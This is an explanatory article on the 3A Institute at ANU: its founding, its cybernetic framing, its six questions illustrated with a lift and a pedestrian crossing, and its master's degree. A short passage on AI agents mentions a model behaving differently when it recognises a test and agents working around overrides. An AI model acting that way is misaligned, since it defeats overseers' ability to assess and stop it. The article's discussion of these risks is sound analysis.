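# The 3A Institute at the Australian National University and its cybernetic approach to autonomous systems

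## Why the institute was founded and what it set out to do

The Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute, or 3A Institute (3Ai), was a research and teaching institute at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell founded it in September 2017 with Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. She wanted to create a new applied science, and in time a new profession, for managing artificial intelligence and other systems that act with little human direction. In 2021 the institute became the ANU School of Cybernetics, which still teaches the master's degree that Bell's staff piloted.

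### The systems it studied

The institute studied cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. Examples include a self-driving truck and a lift that works out for itself which floor to wait at. In Griffith Review's *Touching the future*, Bell lists a wider range of systems that include AI: the electrical grid, railway lines, mine sites, lift shafts and food-supply chains. The institute defined cyber-physical systems a little more narrowly. Its entry in Partnership on AI's *Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute (3A Institute)* describes them as autonomous systems "super-charged" by big data, AI and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection).

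An automated system follows fixed steps, while an autonomous one chooses its actions as conditions change. A driverless train that runs to a timetable on a closed track is automated. A truck that has to distinguish a shadow from a person on the road ahead is closer to autonomous. Many machines fall in between, and the ANU School of Cybernetics still lists the difference between automated and autonomous among the institute's founding questions, without offering an answer.

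Feedback is an older idea, and a thermostat is a simple example. Suppose someone sets the dial to 20 degrees when the room is at 18. The thermostat switches the heater on, its sensor detects the air warming, and at 20 degrees it switches the heater off. When the room cools, the cycle starts again. This is feedback because the result of each action becomes the input for the next. A heater on a simple timer has no feedback, so it runs just as long on a mild day as on a freezing one.

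The thermostat's loop corrects errors, but other feedback loops amplify small changes. For example, a news feed that selects stories based on a reader's earlier clicks can make a mild preference much stronger.

In the 1940s the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. In this view, a heating system includes the thermostat, the person who turns it down and, more distantly, the company that sets the price of heating. Including people in the system would appeal to an anthropologist like Bell, but the institute did not present its work as cybernetics at first. In 2017 Bell and her partners spoke of an "applied science", and the ANU School of Cybernetics describes cybernetics as a framing that the institute's work led to.

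### How it began

The institute came out of a larger plan to rebuild engineering and computing at ANU. Brian Schmidt, an astrophysicist and Nobel laureate, became vice-chancellor (the university's chief executive) in January 2016. On 8 August 2017 he announced a 10-year expansion of courses and facilities in the two fields and stressed the need for more gender diversity among students and staff, according to Research Professional News' *ANU plans overhaul of engineering courses* (2017). ANU's *Managing Change Proposal* (2020) later gave a blunter reason for the expansion, a "legacy of underinvestment" in engineering and computing. It also recorded that the university's council had approved a supplement of $350 million over 15 years, under the name Reimagine, in December 2018, when the institute was already more than a year old.

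Bell was the best-known recruit to this effort. The daughter of an anthropologist, she spent much of her childhood in Aboriginal communities in central and northern Australia, and later earned a doctorate in cultural anthropology at Stanford. She described her move into industry in a talk to the Web Directions conference in Sydney in late 2017, transcribed in Conffab's *Artificial Intelligence*. In 1998 she met an engineer in a bar and brushed him off. He rang every anthropology department in the Bay Area looking for a red-headed Australian, got her home number from Stanford, and offered her lunch. She ended up at the chipmaker Intel, where she stayed for 18 years.

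Intel employed Bell, an anthropologist, even though other firms design the products that use its chips. In TechRadar's *'Intel doesn't design actual products'*, she explained that engineers struggle to design a component well unless they know what it will finally have to deliver. Her research team combined social scientists, interaction designers, human-factors engineers and computer scientists, according to Computer History Museum's *Genevieve Bell*. She led Intel's first user experience laboratory, rose to vice-president and became the first woman the company appointed a senior fellow, as iTnews reported in *ANU poaches Intel's Dr Genevieve Bell* (2017). She spent her last five years there on strategy and forecasting, in a role she described as Intel's chief futurist, tracking where technology, public policy and people were heading and where they were diverging.

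ANU and Data61 jointly approached Genevieve Bell, according to the journalist James Riley in *Expat Genevieve returns to Aust*. She kept her Intel title when she took up a chair in ANU's engineering and computing college. The World Economic Forum's *Genevieve Bell* gives her start date as February 2017. Data61's chief executive, Adrian Turner, told Riley that ANU had asked her to combine data science, design thinking and ethnography (the close observation of how people live) in new approaches to engineering. With Data61 she would explore what it means to be human in a data-driven economy.

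That brief did not include a new discipline. In Conffab's transcript, Bell dates the bigger idea to the earlier conversations that persuaded her to come home. Schmidt told her that engineering needed reimagining. She replied that they should build something new, and he asked what she was going to do about it. Both accounts can be true, since the public announcement of a professorship is a poor place to propose a new science.

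By the launch, Data61 was "Founding Partner" and Turner promised "talent and resources", according to a statement in OpenGov Asia's *ANU announces 10-year plan to develop Artificial Intelligence capabilities*. Turner hoped the work would help seed new industries. When Bell was appointed, he had also asked who decides what counts as fair once algorithms make official decisions. In ANU's *Annual Report 2017* (2018), Schmidt called the institute a joint venture of the university and Data61.

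Sources differ on the institute's exact founding date. ANU College of Systems and Society, the part of the university that now houses the School, gives Saturday 2 September 2017, while others give Monday 4 September. Schmidt's account in the annual report gives only the year, and Startup Daily's *Australian National University partners with CSIRO's Data61 to tackle AI regulations* (2017) reported the news on 5 September. The university's date is the better one to use, though it may mark a formal act rather than an opening.

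The 3A Institute was the first of what became three "innovation institutes" at ANU, which existed alongside the established schools and were free to try other ways of teaching. The 2020 proposal describes all three as "start-up like entities of finite lifetime", so the university always meant the institute to end or turn into something else.

### The case for a new profession

At the launch, Bell told The Canberra Times that the task, "as bolshie as it sounds", was to "build a new applied science". She thought there was room for a third approach to the emerging mix of AI, big-data algorithms and semi-autonomous machinery, alongside computer science and engineering.

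Bell gave the full argument at Web Directions. She said that a technology starts as a device and grows into a system. Steam engines led to trains, trains to railways, and railways to whole transport networks. People who understand the device can't necessarily run the system. Someone who is good with steel under pressure can build a boiler, but a railway needs other knowledge. At that point, she argued, an institution has to train a new kind of person, and she gave three examples of institutions that she said had done so.

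Engineering came first. After the French Revolution, the new regime no longer had the king's authority and had sidelined the priests, so it looked to science for a more stable foundation. The École Polytechnique opened in Paris in 1794 to train engineers who would maintain the new order, and they studied philosophy, law and literature as well as science. Business came next. In 1881 a Philadelphia industrialist offered the University of Pennsylvania $100,000 to train better bookkeepers. The university's president used the money to set up the Wharton School, where scholars later developed theories of managing workers and did some of the first market research.

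Bell's last case was computer science. By the 1960s the United States government was the largest buyer of computers in the world, and each manufacturer supplied its own programs with its machines. Officials worried about this dependence, so they asked George Forsythe, a mathematician at Stanford, for a curriculum that would treat computing in the abstract, apart from any one company's products. In 1968 he presented it to about a thousand people at a meeting of the profession's main society, and universities began teaching it. Bell found this astonishing because she doubted that any single anthropology department could agree on a syllabus.

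Bell simplified this history for her talk, in which she also criticised a World Economic Forum chart for reducing 250 years of industrial change to four neat steps with "not a human in sight". Her own sequence includes people but is nearly as neat. It also lists only successes, so it cannot show how often attempts to found a discipline fail. Bell's group did give this some thought. Advance, a network for Australians abroad, reports that the lessons from the group's work included a comparison of fields that thrived, such as computer science and civil engineering, with information sciences, which "didn't scale".

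Bell thought that AI, algorithms and the Internet of Things had reached the railway moment. They were still separate pieces, but they were fast becoming one system, and the thing to manage would be that system and not the data underneath it. She admitted that she did not know what the new field would be called. She did know the three questions on which it would turn, and they gave the institute its name. Autonomy concerns what it means for a machine to act by itself, agency the limits that people put on it, and assurance how anyone can be confident that the result is safe. (The institute later added three more.)

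In October 2017 she made the argument to a national audience in the Boyer Lectures, which the public broadcaster, the ABC, has run since 1959. The abstract of Bell (2017), in *Boyer Lectures*, presents the four talks as a remedy for poor public understanding of Australia's place in the history of computing. In the live lecture, recorded in Sydney on 21 October and released as Bell (2017), in *Fast, smart and connected*, she proposed how the country should build its digital future. In one passage, quoted in ANU School of Cybernetics' *Reimagining the Design Week keynote for a COVID era* (2021), she asked whether Australians want to be Australian in a data-driven world, "or just another colony of some transnational, commercial empire". She acknowledged that the choice was not so simple, but she posed it because algorithms carry the values of the particular places where people make them.

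At Web Directions, Bell gave a more everyday example. She said Volvo's self-driving test cars had trouble with kangaroos because the designers had modelled roadside danger on caribou. Caribou move on four legs, so they are a fair stand-in for deer, cows and sometimes wombats, but not for kangaroos, which hop. If designs can fail like this abroad, a country that imports them needs people who can spot the mismatch. This is probably the most practical argument Bell made for training such people in Australia.

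Not everyone who heard her thought the questions were new. The blog Higher Education Whisperer (2017), whose writer taught professional ethics to computing students, describes a talk she gave around the launch. He pointed out that machines have acted on their own for decades, and that autonomous weapons are more than a century old. Agency looked to him like the same question as autonomy. His example was the Commonwealth Bank, then facing accusations over 54,000 cases of money laundering. Cash machines had processed the money and a bank is not a person, so he asked who was responsible. On assurance, he said engineers had always had to work out how safe a thing should be, and he routinely set his students that problem.

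Bell would have granted some of this. She told the Web Directions audience that Western philosophers had argued over autonomy for 2,000 years. She claimed that people from several disciplines now had to work on the questions together until they formed a shared body of knowledge. That is a reasonable reply, but if engineers, lawyers and philosophers already handle the separate questions, Bell had to show that the new profession could do something a good mixed team of them could not. In 2017 she had a plan for demonstrating this but no demonstration to offer.

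### The five-year plan

Schmidt's expansion was to run for ten years and covered the whole college. Bell gave herself five, which put her deadline in 2022. The first two years would go on reviewing the literature and making sense of the field, and the other three on getting a curriculum "out to the planet". The statement of aims that ANU published for the institute adds some further products. Together they make a list to check against what followed:

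- by about the end of 2019, a review of existing work and an account of how the field fits together;
- by 2022, an intellectual framework, meaning a set of distinctive "critical questions" and a clear research agenda;
- by 2022, a curriculum that universities elsewhere could teach;
- a first cohort of "engaged scholars";
- a first wave of "certified practitioners".

Some of these goals are much easier to meet than others. An institute can write its own questions and declare its own agenda, but whether its curriculum spreads worldwide depends on other universities, as it did for Forsythe. Neither the aims nor the talk gives a target number of scholars or practitioners, so a single class of graduates might be enough on a generous reading.

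Certification was the most demanding part of the goal. According to Higher Education Whisperer, Bell described engineers as people whom the state certifies and licenses. By that measure, a university degree is not enough, because an outside body must recognise the title. Employers would also have to want it. Bell said from early on that she could not do this alone, and companies later supported the teaching, as iTnews reported in *Microsoft, Macquarie Group and KPMG throw weight behind AI institute*.

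The institute also changed how it described its goal. Bell had first spoken of a new applied science, but from about 2018 the institute spoke of a "new branch of engineering", which the university's timeline now gives as the founding purpose. The later phrase is more modest. In 2017 Bell had presented her project as the next field on the scale of engineering, business and computer science, whereas a branch of engineering would join an existing profession with its own standards and gatekeepers.

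## Cybernetics and the six questions asked of a system

In 2017 Bell drew on the history of railways, business schools and computer science to argue for her new profession. In later essays and talks she relied more on cybernetics. She believed that its founders had asked good questions about computers in the 1940s, and that artificial intelligence had then pushed those questions aside. The institute's six questions are meant to apply the wider view of cybernetics to a particular machine.

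### From the Macy conferences to Dartmouth

Bell makes the argument most fully in *Why we need a cybernetic future*, an essay for the magazine of Australia's academy of technology and engineering. She begins in 1946, when ENIAC, an early general-purpose computer, had just started running and governments, universities and companies were competing to use such machines. Between then and 1953, mathematicians, psychologists, anthropologists, philosophers and others met at ten conferences funded by the Macy Foundation, an American medical charity. According to Bell, they saw the computer as one part of a system that also contained people and the natural environment. She argues that no single discipline could have built cybernetics.

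The 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers conjectured that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bell thinks this project had "fewer voices, and fewer questions". She says it lost the ideas of feedback and of a system that includes people and ecology, along with the habit of questioning the world one is building. In an interview with Gibb (2023), in *The Cyberneticist*, she later compared the change to discussing food by listing ingredients without mentioning the finished dish.

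Bell draws a parallel with the present, when computing power again seems limitless and companies are again rushing to use it. She wants engineers to recover and adapt some, but not all, of the systems thinking of the 1940s, and uses the phrase "for all its madness" when writing about Wiener's cybernetics.

### Checking the history

Anthropologists clearly mattered to the conferences, but Bell, herself an anthropologist, gives them too large a part. She writes that Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson "created and curated" the conferences with Wiener, while the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, which draws on the main histories, gives the two a smaller role. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired all ten meetings, and Frank Fremont-Smith of the Macy Foundation organised them. Mead and Bateson belonged to the core group from the start and planned a day on language in 1948, and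 Mead helped edit the proceedings. Wiener attended none of the meetings after 1950.

The environment also had a smaller place in the Macy meetings than Bell suggests. The historian Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the discussions by topic and counted 17 on whether a logic machine is a good model of brains and computers, 11 on human and social communication, and seven each on neurosis and on similarities between organisms and machines. None of his categories covers the natural environment. In a lecture to public servants, published as Bell (2021) in *After the Pandemic*, Bell herself places the growth of ecological interest later, after Bateson took cybernetics to California. Her trio of people, technology and environment fits the later movement better than it fits the Macy meetings.

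The meetings were also mixed evidence for putting many disciplines in one room. Participants from the harder sciences kept attacking the psychoanalysts, and the core group's only philosopher rarely spoke after the first conference. The biophysicist Max Delbrück, a guest in 1948, later called what he heard "vacuous in the extreme". When McCulloch tried to write up what the group had agreed on, he reported that its members had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". Bell approves of the quarrels, and told Gibb that arguing was "a feature, not a bug". Still, History of Anthropology Review describes the original hope as a universal language for every science, and the failure to produce one in seven years of meetings is an awkward precedent for an institute that wanted to make a single profession out of many.

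According to *Why Is Cybernetics Still Alive?* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the historian Bernard Geoghegan argues that the foundations that funded cybernetics wanted technical fixes for social unrest and a way to promote American capitalism. If he is right, including people in the system could be a way to manage them as well as listen to them.

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of Dartmouth, provides good evidence for the break Bell describes between cybernetics and AI. He wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) quotes his explanation that its "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided". He also wished to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Neither objection has much to do with people or ecology, though.

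AI did not simply drop feedback in 1956. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how the new field took over the research on neural networks that cyberneticians had already begun. AI's leaders drew firm boundaries only in the 1960s, when they favoured programs that manipulate symbols. Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011) draws on unpublished archives and finds "complex relationships" among the fields. Some people were involved in both cybernetics and AI, such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who attended three Macy conferences and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal. Mitchell's *Symbols versus Cybernetics* lists psychologists and neuroscientists among the guests at Dartmouth.

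Neural networks have since returned to the centre of AI, and they learn through a form of feedback. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output and uses the error to adjust the network's connections. According to a review of Kline's book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), AI now includes much of what Wiener would have called cybernetics.

Bell has conceded much of this. In the 2021 lecture she said one could argue that AI was "a direct and immediate product of Cybernetics". A year later, on the Intel podcast *What that Means*, she described AI as cybernetics without the people and the environment, then called the line flippant and said she would not want to make it a serious argument. The narrower claim that does hold up is that the Dartmouth organisers set out to simulate intelligence, and their plan did not focus on the people who would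 live with the machines. Bell's case for asking about those people needs only this claim and does not depend on who chaired a meeting in 1946.

### Six questions about a lift

The institute later added interfaces, indicators and intent to the three headings in its name. Each heading covers several questions. Bell presented all six headings in the TED talk *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI* (Bell, 2020), using a lift in Bligh Street, Sydney, as an example. Video Highlight's summary of the talk explicitly mentions the lift only in connection with autonomy, but the lift can also illustrate the other five headings.

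On the podcast Seriously Social in 2020, Bell explained how such lifts work. Passengers press a button before they get in, and the carriage has no buttons. The system tracks how people move around the building over time. If many of them go out for coffee at 11:30, it has lifts waiting before anyone calls one.

The lift has only partial **autonomy**, because it chooses where to wait but not what the building is for. The ANU School of Cybernetics also wants designers to consider what changes when a machine takes over a human process. An attendant would hold the door for someone on crutches, but software will do so only if a designer thought of it. Engineers can describe what the lift decides, but the building's owner has to say whether it should decide those things.

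**Agency** is about limits: how much the lift may do without a person, whether it may change its behaviour as it learns, and who can override it. The lift should not take more passengers to a burning floor, however many people press the button there. Many lifts have a key switch that lets firefighters take control. The manufacturer, the building manager and the fire service would have to settle these limits together. A lift can therefore have a lot of autonomy but little agency, in the institute's sense, because it chooses freely among 30 floors but only within rules that people set.

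Bell's question about **assurance** covers security, liability, explicability, ethics and law as well as safety. An inspector can test a lift's brakes, but would need records of its software's decisions, and someone able to interpret them, to find out why it keeps leaving one floor without service. Regulators would have to judge whether rules written for cables and brakes are enough, and insurers would want to know who pays if they are not.

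**Interfaces** are the points where people and machines meet. If a lift has no buttons inside, a passenger who chose the wrong floor has no obvious way to correct the mistake. A blind visitor may need a panel that speaks, and people may not realise that an AI system is involved. Bell also counts communication between machines, such as a security gate that calls a lift when someone swipes a card. Designers can propose an interface, but they need passengers, including disabled passengers, to tell them whether it works.

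**Indicators** are the measures of success. Bell wants designers to look beyond productivity and efficiency, which she described on Seriously Social as "values we've imposed on our systems". If a lift company reports an average wait of 20 seconds, a cleaner could still be waiting four minutes every night because the software has learned that hardly anyone travels then. Measuring energy use might favour a different design. The owner usually picks the indicator, though the cleaner would know better what it misses.

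**Intent** covers why the system exists, whom it serves, and how much power the people affected by it have. The ANU School of Cybernetics calls these the last questions "but in some ways the first". An owner might install predictive lifts to save energy, or to fit more tenants into a building with fewer lift shafts. The records that predict the coffee rush could also show an employer which staff take long breaks. The owner and the employer, unlike an engineer, can settle whether that is acceptable, but they may have reasons to avoid the question. The staff whose movements are recorded may never know that anyone asked it.

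### How an indicator shapes a crossing

The choice of indicator can change a system's purpose, even if nobody intends it to. On Intel's podcast, Bell gave the example of a smart city's traffic lights. A system designed to keep cars flowing efficiently will tend to offer fewer pedestrian crossings and less time to use them. This is convenient for drivers but makes crossing harder for people with limited mobility, heavy suitcases or prams.

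In a hypothetical example, a road is 20 metres wide and the lights give pedestrians 30 seconds to cross. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second needs 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 seconds, which leaves five seconds to spare. The city then sets its software to reduce the average delay per car, and the software cuts the crossing time to 20 seconds and gives the other ten to traffic. When the time runs out, the same walker has covered 16 metres and is four metres short of the kerb.

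The indicator improves because cars wait less. A designer who tests the crossing at a walking speed of 1.2 metres a second won't notice a problem either, since a person at that speed gets across in about 17 seconds. Slow walkers may then start to avoid the crossing, so the sensors count fewer pedestrians and the software may shorten the time again. This amplifying feedback loop can keep older people at home without anyone in the city intending it.

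The city could instead measure delay for every person, including those on foot. But the combined delay to a long queue of cars could still outweigh the delay to one slow pedestrian. A minimum crossing time of 25 seconds would be enough for anyone who walks at 0.8 metres a second or faster, while someone who manages only 0.5 would need 40. Asking about indicators makes this choice explicit, but the city still has to decide the slowest walking speed it will allow for.

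### The fish traps and the limits of data

Bell's favourite example of a well-designed system is the set of stone fish traps that Aboriginal people built across a bend of the Barwon River at Brewarrina, in northern New South Wales. The Ngemba people are the custodians of the site, which is also called Baiame's Ngunnhu. Its teardrop-shaped weirs are 1.8 kilometres long in total, according to Sea Gardens' *Baiame's ngunnhu*.

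On UX Podcast's *Digital anthropology*, Bell said the stones were only part of the system. Its builders also needed to understand how the river flowed and how fish behaved, and they had social rules about who tended the traps. The traps were meant to feed several nations when they gathered to trade and hold ceremonies. For Bell, they show that people can design technology around human needs and a particular environment from the start. She also uses the traps' long life to challenge engineers to imagine a system that has to last 10,000 years.

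The age of the Brewarrina fish traps is uncertain. Bell said on Seriously Social that people built them 40,000 years ago, but on UX Podcast she said that archaeologists argue over a range of 4,000 to 40,000 years. Duncan Wright, an archaeologist at her university, told the fishworkers' organisation ICSF that there was no reliable radiocarbon date. He knew of no fish traps in Australia as old as 40,000 years, and most others in New South Wales seem to be less than 1,000 years old. Sea Gardens estimates about 3,000 years. Global Voices' *Australia's Brewarrina fish traps may be the oldest human construction* (2026) still describes the age as scientifically unverified.

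Bell's main point does not depend on the traps' great age. As Wright says, they would be a remarkable achievement even at 1,000 years old. The greater weakness is that Bell chose an example already known to have succeeded. The traps are evidence that a system can combine technical, social and ecological knowledge, but not that asking six questions would help a modern team build one.

Bell, Gould and colleagues applied the same approach to data in *Do more data equal more truth?*, a June 2021 paper for the *Australian Journal of Social Issues*. They argue that a dataset is always a partial snapshot of people and places. They propose "de-centring data", which means studying the whole system around it: the technology, the culture and the environment. They say analysts should ask which assumptions to suspend and what to do once they know that the data is incomplete. They prefer "deeper understanding"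 to simply more truth.

Bell gave an example of this on UX Podcast. A colleague at a scientific organisation had 40 years of fish photographs, which he told her were biased. Researchers had taken them by going off the back of a boat with a camera, which was safe only by day and in good weather, so the collection contained little information about fish at night or in storms. Another 40 years of photographs taken the same way would enlarge the dataset but leave the same gap, and the scientists would need to know how the photographs were taken to understand why.

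The approach gets vaguer when the problem is urgent. After hackers stole customer data from the phone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank, the ANU School of Cybernetics' *What can cybernetics tell us about the Optus and Medibank data hacks?* (2022) recommended starting from the idea that data naturally flows and telling "better stories" about it. This may improve public debate, but a security team also needs to know which records to delete and which connections to close.

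### What the questions leave undecided

The six questions broaden what a designer considers. Someone who works through them for a pedestrian crossing will probably think of slow walkers, whom a designer looking only at traffic flow might miss. This helps prevent failures caused by questions nobody asked. The questions also show which decisions are not for engineers to make.

The six questions don't supply measurements, thresholds, or a rule for trading one answer against another. If a lift can save electricity by making people wait longer, the framework gives no way to decide how many seconds a kilowatt-hour is worth. Two teams could answer every question carefully and build opposite systems. This matters more for a profession than for a discussion group, because an examiner who certifies practitioners must be able to mark an answer wrong. A smaller omission is that none of the six headings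 covers decommissioning a system, which Bell often says her practitioners should know how to do.

She came closest to answering this criticism in her 2021 lecture. She suggested that cybernetics may have lasted because it was "a framework not a prescription", which other people could adopt and change. She recalled an early colleague's advice to do less problem solving and more question asking. By then she had amended the advice to say that people should ask better questions and also "expect better answers".

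The defence is partly fair, because a list of questions can apply to both lifts and mine trucks, while a fixed threshold for lifts would be no use for a mine truck. But looseness also has a drawback. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts Wiener with Shannon, whose theory let engineers work out how best to encode a signal. Wiener's broader vision of organisms and their environments "has resisted precise scientific" formulation. Bell's framework inherits both the breadth of Wiener's vision and the difficulty of formulating it precisely.

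Bell's case for the six questions rests on examples. The ANU School of Cybernetics has since taken one step towards assessment. Its *Designing data to disrupt disadvantage* describes a cybernetic framework for judging how reflexive data professionals are, meaning how well they examine their own part in a system. The framework assesses the person asking the questions, but not whether the resulting system is any better. A direct test would give two groups the same design brief, have only one use the six questions, and compare the faults in what they built.

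### General intelligence and AI agents

By 2020 Bell had set general intelligence aside, writing in her essay on cybernetics that she was "not talking generalised intelligence and singularity". She was interested in the time before that, when AI would be good enough to go into many machines and make imperfect decisions about people's lives. In 2023 she told Gibb about a room full of very smart people who had insisted that robots would inevitably kill everyone. She had replied that people grew up with such stories, but that didn't make them true. Her reply may explain why the fear feels familiar, but it doesn't address the technical arguments for it.

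The AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, fall between a lift and the machines in those stories. The agency questions apply well to them. A company using an agent should know which accounts the agent can open, how much it can spend, whether it may change its own behaviour, and who can stop it.

The assurance questions are less helpful. The institute asks how to reassure the public that a system is safe, which assumes that somebody can find out whether it is. Engineers can run a lift through all its movements, but they can't put an agent through every situation it will meet, and a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The institute's question about overrides covers who has access to them, but not what to do about an agent that can work around them.

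## How the master's degree works and what it has produced

The institute began teaching its new field before it had worked out what the field contained. Bell originally planned for staff to spend three years on case studies and to build up teaching from 2022. In mid-2018 she reversed the order, and the first students started in February 2019. According to the 3A Institute's *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020), she expected the world to change so much by 2021 that organisations needed people with this training immediately.

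Katherine Daniell, who led the institute's research, gave a second reason in *Building a new branch of engineering*. She compared ways of combining disciplines to food. In a salad the ingredients stay separate, in a casserole some dissolve into the sauce, and in a cake they change so completely that nobody can take them out again. A new discipline had to be like the cake, but her colleagues still taught as anthropologists, physicists or lawyers. The students would be the ones to combine the fields this completely, because they had to use all of this knowledge at once.

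This partly explains why a good mixed team would not be enough, because each student would learn to combine the disciplines individually. But that was a prediction, and Daniell admitted that the result might be "just another turn of system science".

### The first cohort and its sponsors

The degree grew out of a plan for a week-long masterclass, according to Bell's speech to the first graduates, printed in the 3A Institute's *Graduation of the #3Aifirstcohort and Director, Genevieve Bell's commencement address* (2020). She and two colleagues sketched the plan as five boxes on an office window on 8 June 2018. A few days later, the dean of her college told her it sounded like enough for a master's degree. Approval through the usual committees would have taken until late October, too late to recruit for 2019, so her staff worked out a faster route and had approval by the end of August.

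Applications opened on 3 September, when Bell had money for 10 students. Staff bet on how many people would apply, and the highest guess was 100. They had 174 applications by the deadline. Bell asked Schmidt for a loan to pay for five more students, then added a sixteenth without telling him. About one applicant in 11 got a place.

Each of the 16 received a tax-free scholarship of $50,000, according to the student newspaper Woroni. Together the scholarships came to $800,000. Microsoft, KPMG and the Macquarie Group agreed to support the programme in late 2018. KPMG's James Mabbott told iTnews this was a "logical extension" of the firm's work on innovation and data. The sponsors also came to events and suggested ideas for students to explore, which gave companies with an interest in selling or using AI some influence over what the class looked at. According to Microsoft's *3A Institute charts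 path to responsible, ethical AI at scale*, the company stayed for a second year and ANU agreed to match its contribution.

The institute treated each year's class as a test of the curriculum. The first students recorded their reactions in video diaries, surveys and review workshops, and staff used these to change the courses during the year. For 2020, staff recruited from more countries to find out whether the material made sense outside Australia. When the pandemic closed the campus a few weeks into the course, they looked at what worked online and for whom. In the 3A Institute's *2021* (2020), staff told applicants that the third class would be the last experimental one and that the degree would stabilise in 2022.

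This feedback loop was limited. The institute described how it gathered opinions but gave no example of a lesson it changed as a result. Students could tell staff how they found the course, and sponsors could say what companies wanted. Neither group could yet say whether graduates made any system safer, because the first class was still months from graduating when the second started in early 2020.

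### A student's year

Applicants for the 2027 class had until 28 August 2026 to send a CV, a cover letter and a "portfolio piece" in any form. Earlier applicants have sent songs, poems, animations and game code. Staff interview shortlisted applicants and admit at most 20.

The newest application pack, ANU School of Cybernetics' *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, asks for a record of intellectual leadership in some field and an ability to work amid uncertainty. The School assumes that applicants have one of these:

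- an honours degree with good grades;
- an ordinary degree with good grades and three years of relevant work;
- eight years of relevant work and a sufficient score in a graduate admission test;
- 15 years of relevant skilled work.

People who meet none of these can still apply, and applicants don't need to know how to code. Similar rules were minimum requirements in 2021, so the School has at least formally relaxed them.

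Staff choose the class as a group rather than simply taking the 20 strongest applicants. They select "on a cohort basis" for a mix of backgrounds, experiences and demographics, according to the John Monash Foundation's *3A Institute launches Master of Applied Cybernetics program for 2021*. Staff wrote in 2020 that working with such different people sometimes caused "the most painful arguments", and the School now rates the programme a "moderate safety risk" for students' psychological wellbeing because of the relationships that form in the cohort.

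The course takes about 40 hours a week, including 12 in class. In the first semester, students spend half their time on framing questions, examining a system and its history before trying to solve a problem. ANU's sample reading list includes a study of how AI engineers think about knowledge, a patent, a podcast about sand and a 1966 memo proposing a summer project on computer vision. Students earn marks for a portfolio, a written analysis and smaller exercises. In 2019, one group working on a talking doll called Cayla had it x-rayed, and Bell told Microsoft that seeing the components had led them to ask different questions.

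The second part of the course covers industry cases. Students study how people plan, build, run and maintain a working system, and learn ways to analyse it and intervene. They apply most of the institute's six questions. The application pack lists this course in the first semester, which is probably a mistake, since it would bring the weekly workload to 60 hours. ANU's description of the framing course puts systems analysis in the second semester.

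**Building a cyber-physical system** runs all year and carries half the credit. In the 2019 outline, ANU warned that the course would not make anyone a qualified programmer and that "it is possible that every project will fail". Students were to learn enough about hardware, programming and machine learning to contribute accurately to a team building such systems. They also wrote a code of practice for documenting the work, for 5 per cent of the marks.

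In a 2019 project, a systems engineer who regulated medical devices, a theoretical chemist, a computer science teacher and a psychologist built Cognitive Cubes, a set of blocks containing sensors and actuators. The system tracks how a player uses the blocks to solve a logic puzzle and picks the next puzzle to suit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw the cubes on a visit and liked the idea of lessons that adapt to each child. A student who had taken the framing course should also ask who can see the record of how each child thinks.

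The first cohort finished in early 2020 with individual projects for industry and research partners. Hrishikesh Desai, for example, looked at how leaders' values reach the employees who develop AI. Students in the current one-year degree spend 140 hours with a partner organisation and keep a journal, which staff mark as pass or fail. Those who want a larger research project can take the Advanced version, which adds a semester. Many of the 2025 class chose it.

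The 2027 fee is $39,925 for Australian students and $57,640 for overseas students. ANU's *Master of Applied Cybernetics* lists the 2021 fees as $35,180 and $46,910, so the domestic fee has risen by 13 per cent and the overseas fee by 23 per cent. Many students pay less. The School advertised government-subsidised places for 2026, and Woroni reports that most students have tax-free scholarships of $34,000. ANU asked the newspaper to retract that article. In January 2026 the newspaper's editors kept the article in amended form and apologised for failing to put the scholarships in context. ANU has since declined to tell the journalist Julie Hare how many students hold scholarships or what they are worth.

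### From "new applied science" to "cybernetics"

The degree has had "applied cybernetics" in its title since the first class, but its courses did not at first.

| Part of the degree | 2019 | 2021 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing questions | Fundamentals of a New Applied Science I | Framing Questions about Cyber-physical Systems | Framing Questions about Cybernetic Systems |
| Industry cases | Fundamentals of a New Applied Science II | Cybernetics Practice for Cyber-Physical Systems | Cybernetic Practice |
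| Laboratory | New Applied Science: Lab | Building Cyber-Physical Systems | Building Cyber-Physical Systems |

The latest title change also widened the subject. ANU defines cybernetic systems as having human, technological and environmental components, so the term could cover a river and the people who fish in it as well as a self-driving truck. Only the laboratory course still has "cyber-physical" in its title.

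The School no longer describes the degree as engineering. In its application pack, it answers the question of whether this is a science or an engineering degree by calling it "a degree in the field of cybernetics". ANU accredits the degree itself, as Australian universities normally do, and no outside body has accredited it. One of the scholarships now carries the name of Engineers Australia, the national body for engineers, but this does not make graduates the certified practitioners described in Bell's five-year plan.

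### Short courses and doctorates

The institute turned some of the master's material into short courses and tested them in large Australian companies while the first class was still studying. The first course was called Thinking Beyond AI, according to the 3A Institute's *3Ai's shortlisting in the AFR Higher Education Awards reinforces our commitment* (2020). Woroni reports that the School's microcredentials, short qualifications for government and business, cost $2,310 each.

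These programmes reach more people than the degree does. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) reports that hundreds took part in 2025, many of them public servants. That year the School also began teaching undergraduates and ran workshops for teachers, high-school students and others on how large language models work. But a workshop or a few days' training is much less than a year of study in Canberra, and attendance figures don't show what people learned.

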